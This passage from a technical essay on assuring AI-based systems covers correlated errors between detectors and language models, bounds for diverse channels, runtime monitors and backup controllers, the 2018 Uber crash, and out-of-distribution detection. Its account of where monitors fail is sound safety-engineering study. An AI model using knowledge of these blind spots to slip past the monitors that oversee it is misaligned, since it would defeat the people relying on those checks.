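| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Distance makes objects harder for both detectors, but it doesn't fully explain the shared misses, because even within each distance band the two miss the same objects more often than the product rule predicts. The percentages are a poor guide to real cars, which follow an object over many frames and use better software. The excess over the product rule is more informative, though it looks small partly because these detectors miss so much. Each misses about a sixth of nearby objects, so the joint rate for those objects can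 be at most about five times the product. If each missed one object in 10,000, the joint rate could be up to 10,000 times the product.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes when it is fair to assume that sensors fail independently and when it isn't. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances correctly. But a software fault can freeze or delay the sensors' data before the car combines them, and bad weather can coincide with a worn or misaligned sensor. Such a combination can look like an ordinary cluttered scene, so detectors designed for one fault at a time may miss it.

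Researchers have measured shared errors on the largest scale in language models. The results matter wherever one model checks another's work, although these models do not steer cars. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second set, which more of the models had answered, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the second set, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and two models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. The analysis did not measure shared training data separately, although models from one company probably share much of it.

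The more accurate two models were, the more their wrong answers coincided, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. Improving both layers may therefore make their remaining failures overlap more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and also found that their errors were correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

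Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer will mislead almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating, for each question, how often all the other models' wrong answers coincide, and using that rate as the baseline for the pair under test. An engineer can reduce the agreement that comes from models being related by choosing a less closely related one, but a question that misleads every model will mislead the replacement too.

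### Better than one layer, by an unknown amount

A second layer usually helps even when failures are dependent. Among Knight and Leveson's programs, a single version failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, and a majority vote of three failed on 0.4 in 10,000, about 18 times fewer. If failures had been independent, voting would have reduced them about 600 times. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced failures about 30 times, roughly half of what independence would predict. Littlewood and Rushby also cite the Airbus fleets, which have flown a very large number of hours with apparently no critical failure in the functions that use diverse software. Bloomfield and Rushby report evidence that ensembles of perception models are more reliable than their individual members.

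The benefit depends on how a system combines its layers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. If stopping is always safe, a car can avoid this problem by stopping whenever either layer detects a pedestrian. In the test by Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector alone missed 15.6% of objects within 10 metres, and the two detectors together missed 5.2%. Stopping on either detection also causes more false alarms, and on a motorway an unnecessary stop can itself be dangerous.

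Littlewood and Rushby conclude that diversity works on average, but that there is very little evidence of how much, and that estimating its benefit for a particular system remains very difficult. The measured results support this, ranging from a 30-fold gain in the NASA programs to a threefold gain for nearby objects and a loss for the vote on Colombian law. An engineer may therefore have good reason to expect some improvement from a second layer but still have no number to put in an assurance case.

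### A channel simple enough to be fault-free

Littlewood and Rushby found an arrangement in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. It grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, and its target was at most one failure per thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no dangerous faults.

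Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B has a fault. Whether B has a fault was settled when engineers built it and does not vary from one demand to the next. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, but it cannot make B more likely to contain a fault. So, for known values of p_A and p_B,

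P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Suppose tests show that A fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that B has no dangerous fault. The chance that both fail on the same demand is then at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. A can be a neural network, because engineers need to know only its failure rate, not how it works.

If B is instead a second neural network that also fails once in 10,000 demands, it almost certainly fails on some inputs, so p_B is practically 1 rather than 0.01 and the bound stays at 10⁻⁴. The second network may well prevent many accidents, but the bound doesn't reflect this. A more sophisticated B can therefore weaken the safety argument even if it fails less often.

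In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and one mistake can undermine both estimates. If A fails unexpectedly in testing, for example, assessors may doubt that anyone understood the requirements both channels share. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the probability of such a shared mistake, C, making the bound approximately C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, the same limit that British nuclear assessors apply to common-cause faults. With the figures above, the bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from C. For a reactor that needs an emergency shutdown once a year, this is still only about one failure per billion hours. The same bound is much less reassuring for a car in city traffic, which may meet several dangerous situations in an hour.

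A single failure in testing, or a fault found by analysis, disproves the claim that B is fault-free, and Littlewood and Rushby then require engineers to replace the whole channel. If B never fails, *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how engineers can use a record of demands without a system failure to update a cautious estimate of the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

Fault-free has a demanding meaning here. B must never fail dangerously on any demand that the claim covers, even if its code matches its specification perfectly. An emergency brake that ignores sideways collisions therefore has p_B = 1 for collisions in general. Its designers can narrow the claim to the situations the brake can handle. If those make up a share c of A's failures, the bound, leaving C aside, becomes

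p_A × [(1 − c) + c × p_B]

With c = 0.9 and the earlier figures, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Proving the brake free of faults would lower it only to 10⁻⁵, whereas raising c to 0.99 would lower it to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The share c also depends on how the AI fails, so retraining the AI can change c even if the brake stays the same.

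## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

The last bound in the previous section depends on c, the share of the AI's dangerous failures that a simpler channel can handle. That channel is usually a monitor and a backup controller, and c depends on how well the two work together.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Seto and colleagues described this arrangement in 1998 under the name Simplex. One controller performs well but is too complex to verify. A plainer one, which engineers have verified, takes over before the complex one can do damage. Lui Sha, who applied the idea to aircraft in 2001, called it using simplicity to control complexity. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace its development into an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, first published in 2017. The revised edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft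 Systems* (2021), and its name for the method is runtime assurance. A system of this kind repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs:

1. The AI works out a command, such as a steering angle.
2. An input manager checks the data that the protective components will use. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements with one another.
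3. The monitor compares the AI's command, or the behaviour of the whole vehicle, with a threshold.
4. A switch passes on the AI's command if it is acceptable, and the backup controller's command if it is not.
5. Once the danger has passed, the monitor may return control to the AI.

The threshold lies inside an outer limit, the edge of safe behaviour. For a drone that must stay within a block of airspace, the outer limit is the boundary of the block, and the threshold is far enough inside it for the drone to turn round. The backup controller flies the drone when it is between the two limits. It may bring the drone back inside the threshold and return control to the AI, or keep it flying safely between the limits. If the drone crosses the outer limit, the protection has failed.

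The untrusted component can be a person. The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic system that leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands back control when the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. ASTM uses this type of system as a worked example and treats the pilot as the unassured function.

ASTM requires designers to assure every protective component to the level that the hazard demands. The AI itself can be a learned component or a commercial product whose source code nobody will release, and its developers can update it after approval with few changes to the certificate. (Whether an unchanged monitor still catches the errors of a retrained AI is a separate question.)

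Current aviation practice is stricter. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that if the protective components need the most demanding level of rigour, DAL A, the AI may drop only two levels, to DAL C. The monitor must also detect all the AI's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the AI may disable the monitor. Isolating the components can probably meet the last requirement. Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the detection requirements for a neural network, although they find the evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation compelling.

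ASTM also has a procedure for working out where the protection applies. Engineers list the operating points at which each monitor can detect misbehaviour (the sets M₁, M₂ and so on) and those at which each backup controller can keep the system safe (R₁, R₂ and so on). The protected region is

D = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

The formula requires at least one monitor and at least one backup to work at every point in D, and designers must prevent the system from operating anywhere else. However, a point can satisfy the formula and still be unprotected. Suppose a drone's monitor detects excessive speed but not a boundary crossing, and its backup can turn the drone round but not slow it down. The point belongs to both sets, but the drone has no protection against either hazard. Nagarajan and colleagues avoid this by requiring a monitor that can trigger a suitable backup, which in practice means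 repeating the analysis for each hazard.

### When the guarantee holds

A handover prevents an accident only if the monitor detects the danger in time, a safe response still exists at that moment, and the backup controller can carry it out. Suppose each condition holds in 99% of the cases where the ones before it hold. Then the handover succeeds in 0.99³, or about 97%, of dangerous situations. If the AI creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, the protected system still fails about three times in a million hours.

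A braking car shows how the conditions depend on physical assumptions. If the car travels at speed v, the brakes take effect after a delay τ, and the car then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

A car moving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, travels about 7 metres during a 0.5-second delay before braking. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 14 metres, so the car needs about 21 metres to stop. A designer could have the monitor apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is 21 metres ahead, and could prove that the car will never hit a stationary obstacle that the monitor detects by that distance.

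The proof assumes that the road has enough grip for the car to brake at a = 7 m/s². On a slippery road that allows only 3.5 m/s², the car needs about 35 metres to stop. If it starts its emergency stop at 21 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. The monitor, the switch and the brakes have all worked as designed, and the proof contains no mathematical error, but the guarantee fails because someone chose the value of a for a dry road.

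The designer could set the threshold at 35 metres for all roads, but at 50 km/h the monitor would then intervene a second earlier on dry roads, often for things the AI was about to deal with. The designer could instead keep the 21-metre threshold and limit the car to about 37 km/h on slippery roads, but this requires a way to determine how slippery the road is. Fenn and colleagues review a proposal for self-driving cars that uses an AI's estimate of a quantity such as tyre grip, but substitutes a worst-case value whenever the AI's stated uncertainty is too high. They point out that the method fails when the AI's estimate is wrong but its stated uncertainty is low.

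Each extra tenth of a second of delay also adds 1.4 metres at this speed. ASTM requires designers to account for the whole period from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to select and start the backup.

Sometimes a monitor cannot detect a hazard until it is too late for any safe response. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road will hit the child at about 32 km/h, even if the monitor reacts at once. At about 40 km/h, the car could have stopped in time. To guarantee safety in this case, the monitor must slow the car beside parked vans before any child appears, which requires it to recognise a parked van and what it might hide.

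### What the monitor has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a machine's model of the world into a local model, which records what is where, and a domain model, which describes how things behave. The braking formula is a domain model. Engineers can write it down, test it and argue about its assumptions. They can protect a machine with conventional components when they can also obtain the local model by conventional means.

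A drone confined to a block of airspace by a geofence meets this condition because its navigation system does not need to recognise anything in a picture. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a feasibility study of geofencing at the German Aerospace Center for a low-flying cargo aircraft. If the aircraft breaches its geofence, the protective system ends the flight to keep the aircraft from flying over a populated area. Engineers still have to allow for wind and navigation errors, but they can measure both. The guarantee is narrow because a geofence does not protect against another aircraft inside the boundary. That is enough for some uses, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that a similar "virtual cage" would suit many robots.

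The local model for a city car includes pedestrians, cyclists, road markings and parked vans. A monitor can use radar and simple rules to work out the distance to a large object ahead, but it usually needs machine learning to distinguish a person about to step off the kerb from one waiting for a bus. The monitor then has the same specification and testing problems as the AI. Fenn and colleagues call the problem circular, because assuring what the AI perceives would require assured perception.

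Several designs try to avoid the circularity by having the monitor check something easier. Checking whether the AI's output is right for its input would require the specification that a learned component lacks. A monitor that checks only whether the output is safe still needs information about the surroundings, because a steering command that is safe on an empty road may be fatal on a busy one.

A more promising option is a separate sensor for conditions known to degrade the AI. The runway network described earlier made much larger errors at night, so a monitor could use a simple light sensor to determine when to stop relying on the network. This works for weaknesses developers have already found and understood. Detecting unfamiliar inputs in general is harder, and many of the proposed out-of-distribution detectors are themselves learned models.

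A system can also correct the AI's output instead of replacing it. Object detectors draw a box around each thing they find, but the box may not cover all of it. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method by Schuster and colleagues that enlarges every box by a factor calculated from the detector's accuracy on its training images. A theorem guarantees that the enlarged box contains the whole object if the original box overlapped it and the detector is no less accurate in service than in training. The method doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian completely, because there is no box to enlarge.

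Bloomfield and Rushby propose protecting a car with both conventional and learned systems, using nuclear power stations as a model. In a power station, an operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when conditions drift towards danger, and a highly assured shutdown system acts as the last resort. In a car, a second AI with its own perception could serve as the limitation system. Suppose the main AI classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency brake would detect an unknown obstacle at the last moment and stop hard. The second AI could also treat the object as an unknown obstacle, but early enough to change lanes. This would make interventions fewer and gentler, though the safety claim would still rest on the simple brake.

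They also suggest fitting several conventional backups, each designed for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range sensing with speed control on a highway. An assured detector would choose between them. Each backup would have a simpler task, but the choice of backup would become safety-critical.

### When the switch becomes the hard part

With one threshold and one backup, the switching rule is a comparison that an engineer can check by hand. Real vehicles often need several monitors, and their outputs can conflict. One may signal for hard braking because of a pedestrian ahead while another signals that a lorry is following too closely. ASTM requires an arbitrator, a component that chooses exactly one source of commands whatever the monitors' outputs.

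The number of cases the switching logic must handle grows quickly as monitors and backups are added. Five monitors, each triggered or not, and three backups, each available or not, give 2⁵ × 2³ = 256 combinations. The right choice in each may depend on speed, position and how far the monitors can be trusted at that moment. Fenn and colleagues argue that, in general, the switching logic must decide under uncertainty and may itself be a complex function, possibly a learned one. Assuring the protective system would then be at least as hard as assuring the AI.

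Another, less obvious problem is where the switching rules come from. If developers discover during training that a landing system performs badly in low sun, they may have the monitor switch to the backup in those conditions. Safety then depends on a definition of low sun that was developed along with the AI, under a less rigorous process than the monitor requires. Similarly, if the monitor receives images that the AI's own software has already resized and filtered, that software needs the same assurance as the monitor.

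This argument rests on engineering practice rather than measurement, and it does not apply everywhere. A geofence, for example, has simple switching logic. Fenn and colleagues are more hopeful where engineers can specify the logic precisely, because engineers may then be able to verify it formally, even if a neural network implements it. The difficulty mainly affects systems that need to make many judgements about their surroundings, which are also the systems where people most want to use AI.

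### Demonstrations on the taxiway

Aircraft taxiing is a fairly easy test for this architecture, because the aircraft moves slowly over marked ground and can usually stop safely. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University and other partners, built a demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. When they put a simulated defect into the learned component, the runtime monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

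The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* says the project was a response to the difficulty of certifying learned components. Collins Aerospace's slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), connect the project with innocuity. Engineers cannot rule out unintended functions in a neural network by looking for unrequired code, so the Collins design tries to stop unintended behaviour from having dangerous effects.

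The demonstration shows that the components can work together in an aircraft application. It gives much less evidence about c, because the team chose the defect. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 99% of the AI's dangerous failures, testers would need to see it catch about 300 in a row, by the same calculation that gave 3/L for failure-free testing. The failures would also have to be representative of those in service. If the AI fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting 300 natural failures takes about 3 million hours. Planting defects is far quicker, but someone then has to justify the claim that they resemble natural ones.

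NASA researchers have worked on a similar task, in which a camera and a neural network guide an uncrewed aircraft down the centre of a runway. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, extends a statistical analysis tool called SYSAI and combines it with runtime monitoring to help meet the assurance objectives in European guidelines for machine learning in aviation. The combination makes sense because analysis before flight can reveal where the network performs badly, and a monitor can then watch for those conditions. The combination will not reveal conditions that the analysis never sampled.

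Regulators are using such trials to work out what to require. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated learned taxiing and runway safety systems on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA research centre. Boeing worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on the project, which aimed to establish regulatory requirements for safety-related AI.

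### Hazards that monitors create

A monitor can cause accidents as well as prevent them. NASA guidance on runtime assurance requires a protective scheme to be fit for its purpose and to introduce no new hazards. The most common worry is false alarms.

Suppose a car's monitor checks for danger ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 10 million. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it brakes unnecessarily about once every 280 hours. If the AI creates a real danger once in 10,000 hours, there are about 36 false alarms for every real one. Suppose one unnecessary emergency stop in 100,000 leads to a death, for instance when a motorcycle hits the car from behind. False alarms then cause about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The monitor may still prevent many more deaths than it causes, but the deaths from false alarms alone exceed the stricter targets for self-driving cars, which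 began at 3 × 10⁻⁹.

ASTM advises designers to set the threshold so that the false alarm rate is acceptable, which usually means intervening later or requiring stronger evidence of danger. Either change makes the monitor more likely to miss a real danger or react too late. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, though a better sensor can improve the trade-off.

Switching can also be dangerous when the alarm is correct. If the AI is holding a car in a bend and the backup starts with the wheels straight, the handover can throw the car off course. ASTM's rules require designers to prevent harmful jolts of this kind. Designers should also prevent chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth. This can happen if the backup brakes until the distance is just acceptable, the AI speeds up again, and the monitor intervenes again. One remedy is to return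 control to the AI only after the car is well clear of the threshold, but this leaves the less capable backup in charge for longer.

The layers affect each other even when none of them has intervened. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a self-driving car's main AI has to anticipate when the emergency brake will activate. It may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe but choose a worse one because the first would probably trigger the brake. Designers therefore have to develop the layers together, yet keep them different enough that one mistake does not make them all fail.

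### The Uber crash

The fatal Uber crash of March 2018 involved many of these problems. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph at night, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise. It struck a woman who was crossing the road away from any crosswalk.

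| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
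| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changing labels did so much harm because the software was designed to discard its record of an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed. Without that record, it could not detect that the pedestrian was moving sideways, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to give her a history, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as it did for any vehicle or bicycle. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had reported encountering such pedestrians.

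At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds it recognised an emergency but, by design, held back the brakes for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

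The rule applied when preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash at the end of the one-second period, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. If an obstacle stays in the car's path, the required braking rises as the distance shrinks, so braking that exceeds the limits at the start of the period will exceed them by more at the end.

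The limits mattered at least as much as the pause. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² maximum and would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been roughly 23 mph. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² (0.92 g) on that road, so the system could not use all the available braking.

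That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. But it also found that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

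The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and an automatic emergency brake, both of which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them. These conflicts between layers were real, but Uber resolved them by disabling Volvo's layer, even though its own system did not fully match what that layer could do.

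Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency brake avoided a collision in 17 of them, largely because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The brake was also rated for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed on the approach. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The factory brake would therefore probably have prevented her death, although it was much simpler than the system that replaced it.

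After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority, and kept the factory braking system on. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Braking distances at that speed are about a third of those at 45 mph, so a monitor has much more time to determine whether a danger is real.

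## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and putting error bounds on predictions

A light sensor can guard against the runway network's weakness at night only because engineers already know about that weakness. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag conditions that nobody anticipated. Other methods attach an error bound to each prediction, such as a set of labels that contains the right one 90% of the time.

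*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates several ways a network that reads traffic signs can fail. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that is in its training data, and comparing inputs with that data is unlikely to reveal this failure.

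### From score to alarm

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible label k a number z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A detector calculates a score from these outputs, or from the values in an earlier layer, which engineers call features. It raises an alarm if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Three scores are common.

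- Maximum softmax probability is the largest p_k. The idea is that a network should be less sure about things it has never seen.
- The energy score is log Σ_j e^(z_j). It keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 2 and −3, but the energy scores are about 10 and 2.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features are from the average features of the nearest class, relative to how much they normally vary. A deviation of 1 matters far more in a feature that normally varies by 0.1 than in one that normally varies by 10.

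Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The other 5% cause false alarms, on average one every two seconds for a camera that takes ten frames a second. To compare detectors, researchers report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass at this threshold. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

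A detector can also work without the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) describes one built for a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and flags the image if any of them is outside the normal range for the training data. A separate check runs first to confirm that the aircraft is on a permitted approach path. That check can't detect fog, because an aircraft in fog may still be on a permitted path. An image can also resemble the original training data without showing a permitted approach. Only 64% of the original 12,212 training images showed one, so the team removed the rest before training.

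### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An alarm is most useful when the network is about to make a mistake. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well unfamiliarity predicts mistakes. They simulated a perfect detector by using the dataset each image came from to decide whether it was unfamiliar. In one group of tests, the unfamiliar images showed things the network had no label for, so every answer it gave on those images was wrong. In most of these tests, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or maliciously altered versions of familiar ones.

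The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses depends heavily on how common those inputs are. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on all unfamiliar ones, and 1% of inputs in service are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 inputs, the 9,900 familiar ones produce 495 errors and the 100 unfamiliar ones produce 100. A perfect detector would catch only 100 of the 595 errors, or 17%.

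Detectors also reject inputs that the network would have handled correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of their test images, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded four right answers for every wrong one. Hodge and colleagues likewise warn against treating unfamiliar inputs as unsafe, although an assurance case written for the intended conditions does not support a claim of safety outside them.

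Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why scores taken from a classifier are often poor even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. A network is trained only to separate its own classes, so it may not learn the features that would distinguish other things from them. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance, one such score, achieved an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing, because the features that distinguish a cat from a truck look much the same in a dog as in a cat.

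Training on examples of unfamiliar images and using larger models help only partly. Li and colleagues trained another network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of odd images reduced its accuracy on noisy or altered images by more than 10%. Detection improved slowly as models got larger. Even a model trained on internet-scale data left an error of more than 5%, measured by AUROC, that no detector using its features could have removed.

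Some researchers therefore try to predict the network's errors directly. Dario and colleagues' system has a third monitor, which records the range of internal values that accompany correct detections and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares an object detector with a large general-purpose model to catch failures in which the detector's own features look normal. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues use deliberately degraded images to train a monitor that predicts the safety risk of each output (*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, 2024).

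These methods have a better target, but they still infer the error from indirect signs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that the lack of ground truth while the system is running limits monitoring. A monitor trained on degraded images also depends on natural failures resembling the artificial ones.

### What no detector can learn

More data and better algorithms will not produce a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They consider an algorithm that trains only on familiar examples and is then tested on an unknown mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if, as the training examples increase, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any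 detector of the chosen type could achieve. The error must also approach that minimum at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

If those combinations include data that overlap, so that the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar, detection is not learnable for any useful type of detector. The more surprising theorem concerns data that never overlap. Even then, detection is not learnable across all such combinations if three conditions hold:

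- for every possible input, at least one detector of the chosen type would flag it;
- the type has a finite VC dimension, which measures how many inputs its detectors can sort in every possible way;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs such a detector can accept as familiar.

In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible, and networks of a fixed size generally have one. Detection is harder because the training examples leave gaps, and the algorithm cannot determine which gaps contain familiar data and which contain something new. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection in the non-overlapping case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because the number is so large. With 256 brightness levels per pixel,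 even the runway network's 8-by-16-pixel images have about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the type of detector and no fixed limit on the number of examples. But they found that detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar data always lie more than some known distance τ from all familiar data. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as training examples fill the region where familiar data lie.

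That assumption is reasonable for telling brain scans from heart scans, but doubtful for a street scene in which one small object is new, since most of the picture is familiar. Hodge and colleagues point out that two things with very different meanings may have similar textures and shapes, so an algorithm that compares these features may find little distance between them. The theorems don't rule out good detectors of particular changes, and detectors perform very differently from one kind of change to another.

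### Tests on realistic shifts

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), one of the most thorough recent comparisons, tested 24 detectors on 14 medical imaging datasets covering tissue samples, surgical videos and brain scans. The table gives average results for five of the detectors on unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, where an undetected change is most likely to cause a misdiagnosis.

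| Detector | AUROC | Unfamiliar images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 96% | 12% |
| ViM, which combines features and logits | 81% | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 79% | 51% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 53% | 92% |
| Energy score | 49% | 92% |

The winner's lead is partly misleading. Its designers used some unfamiliar examples to decide how much weight to give each layer, and it is best at detecting changes of colour and texture, such as those caused by a different scanner. It did much worse when the scanner and laboratory stayed the same and only the type of cell changed.

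The confidence-based scores failed because the network was often more confident about unfamiliar images. When it identified a surgical tool as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic operations on pigs. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that the best detectors for everyday photographs are often not the best for medical images, so a good score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a new use.

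*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tested detectors using mostly German street scenes as familiar data and Indian road scenes as unfamiliar data. Two simple statistical detectors missed fewer than 1% of the Indian scenes. Two published methods missed 94% and nearly 100%, apparently because averaging their scores over a scene can hide the difference. The simple detectors' result is impressive, but recognising that a car is in a different country is easier than recognising which frames it will misread.

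*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five out-of-distribution detectors on that harder task, checking whether they could tell a robot control model's failed attempts from its successful ones. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed) was between 54% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. On a physical robot, one of the five reached between 63% and 78%.

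### One real alarm in 10,000

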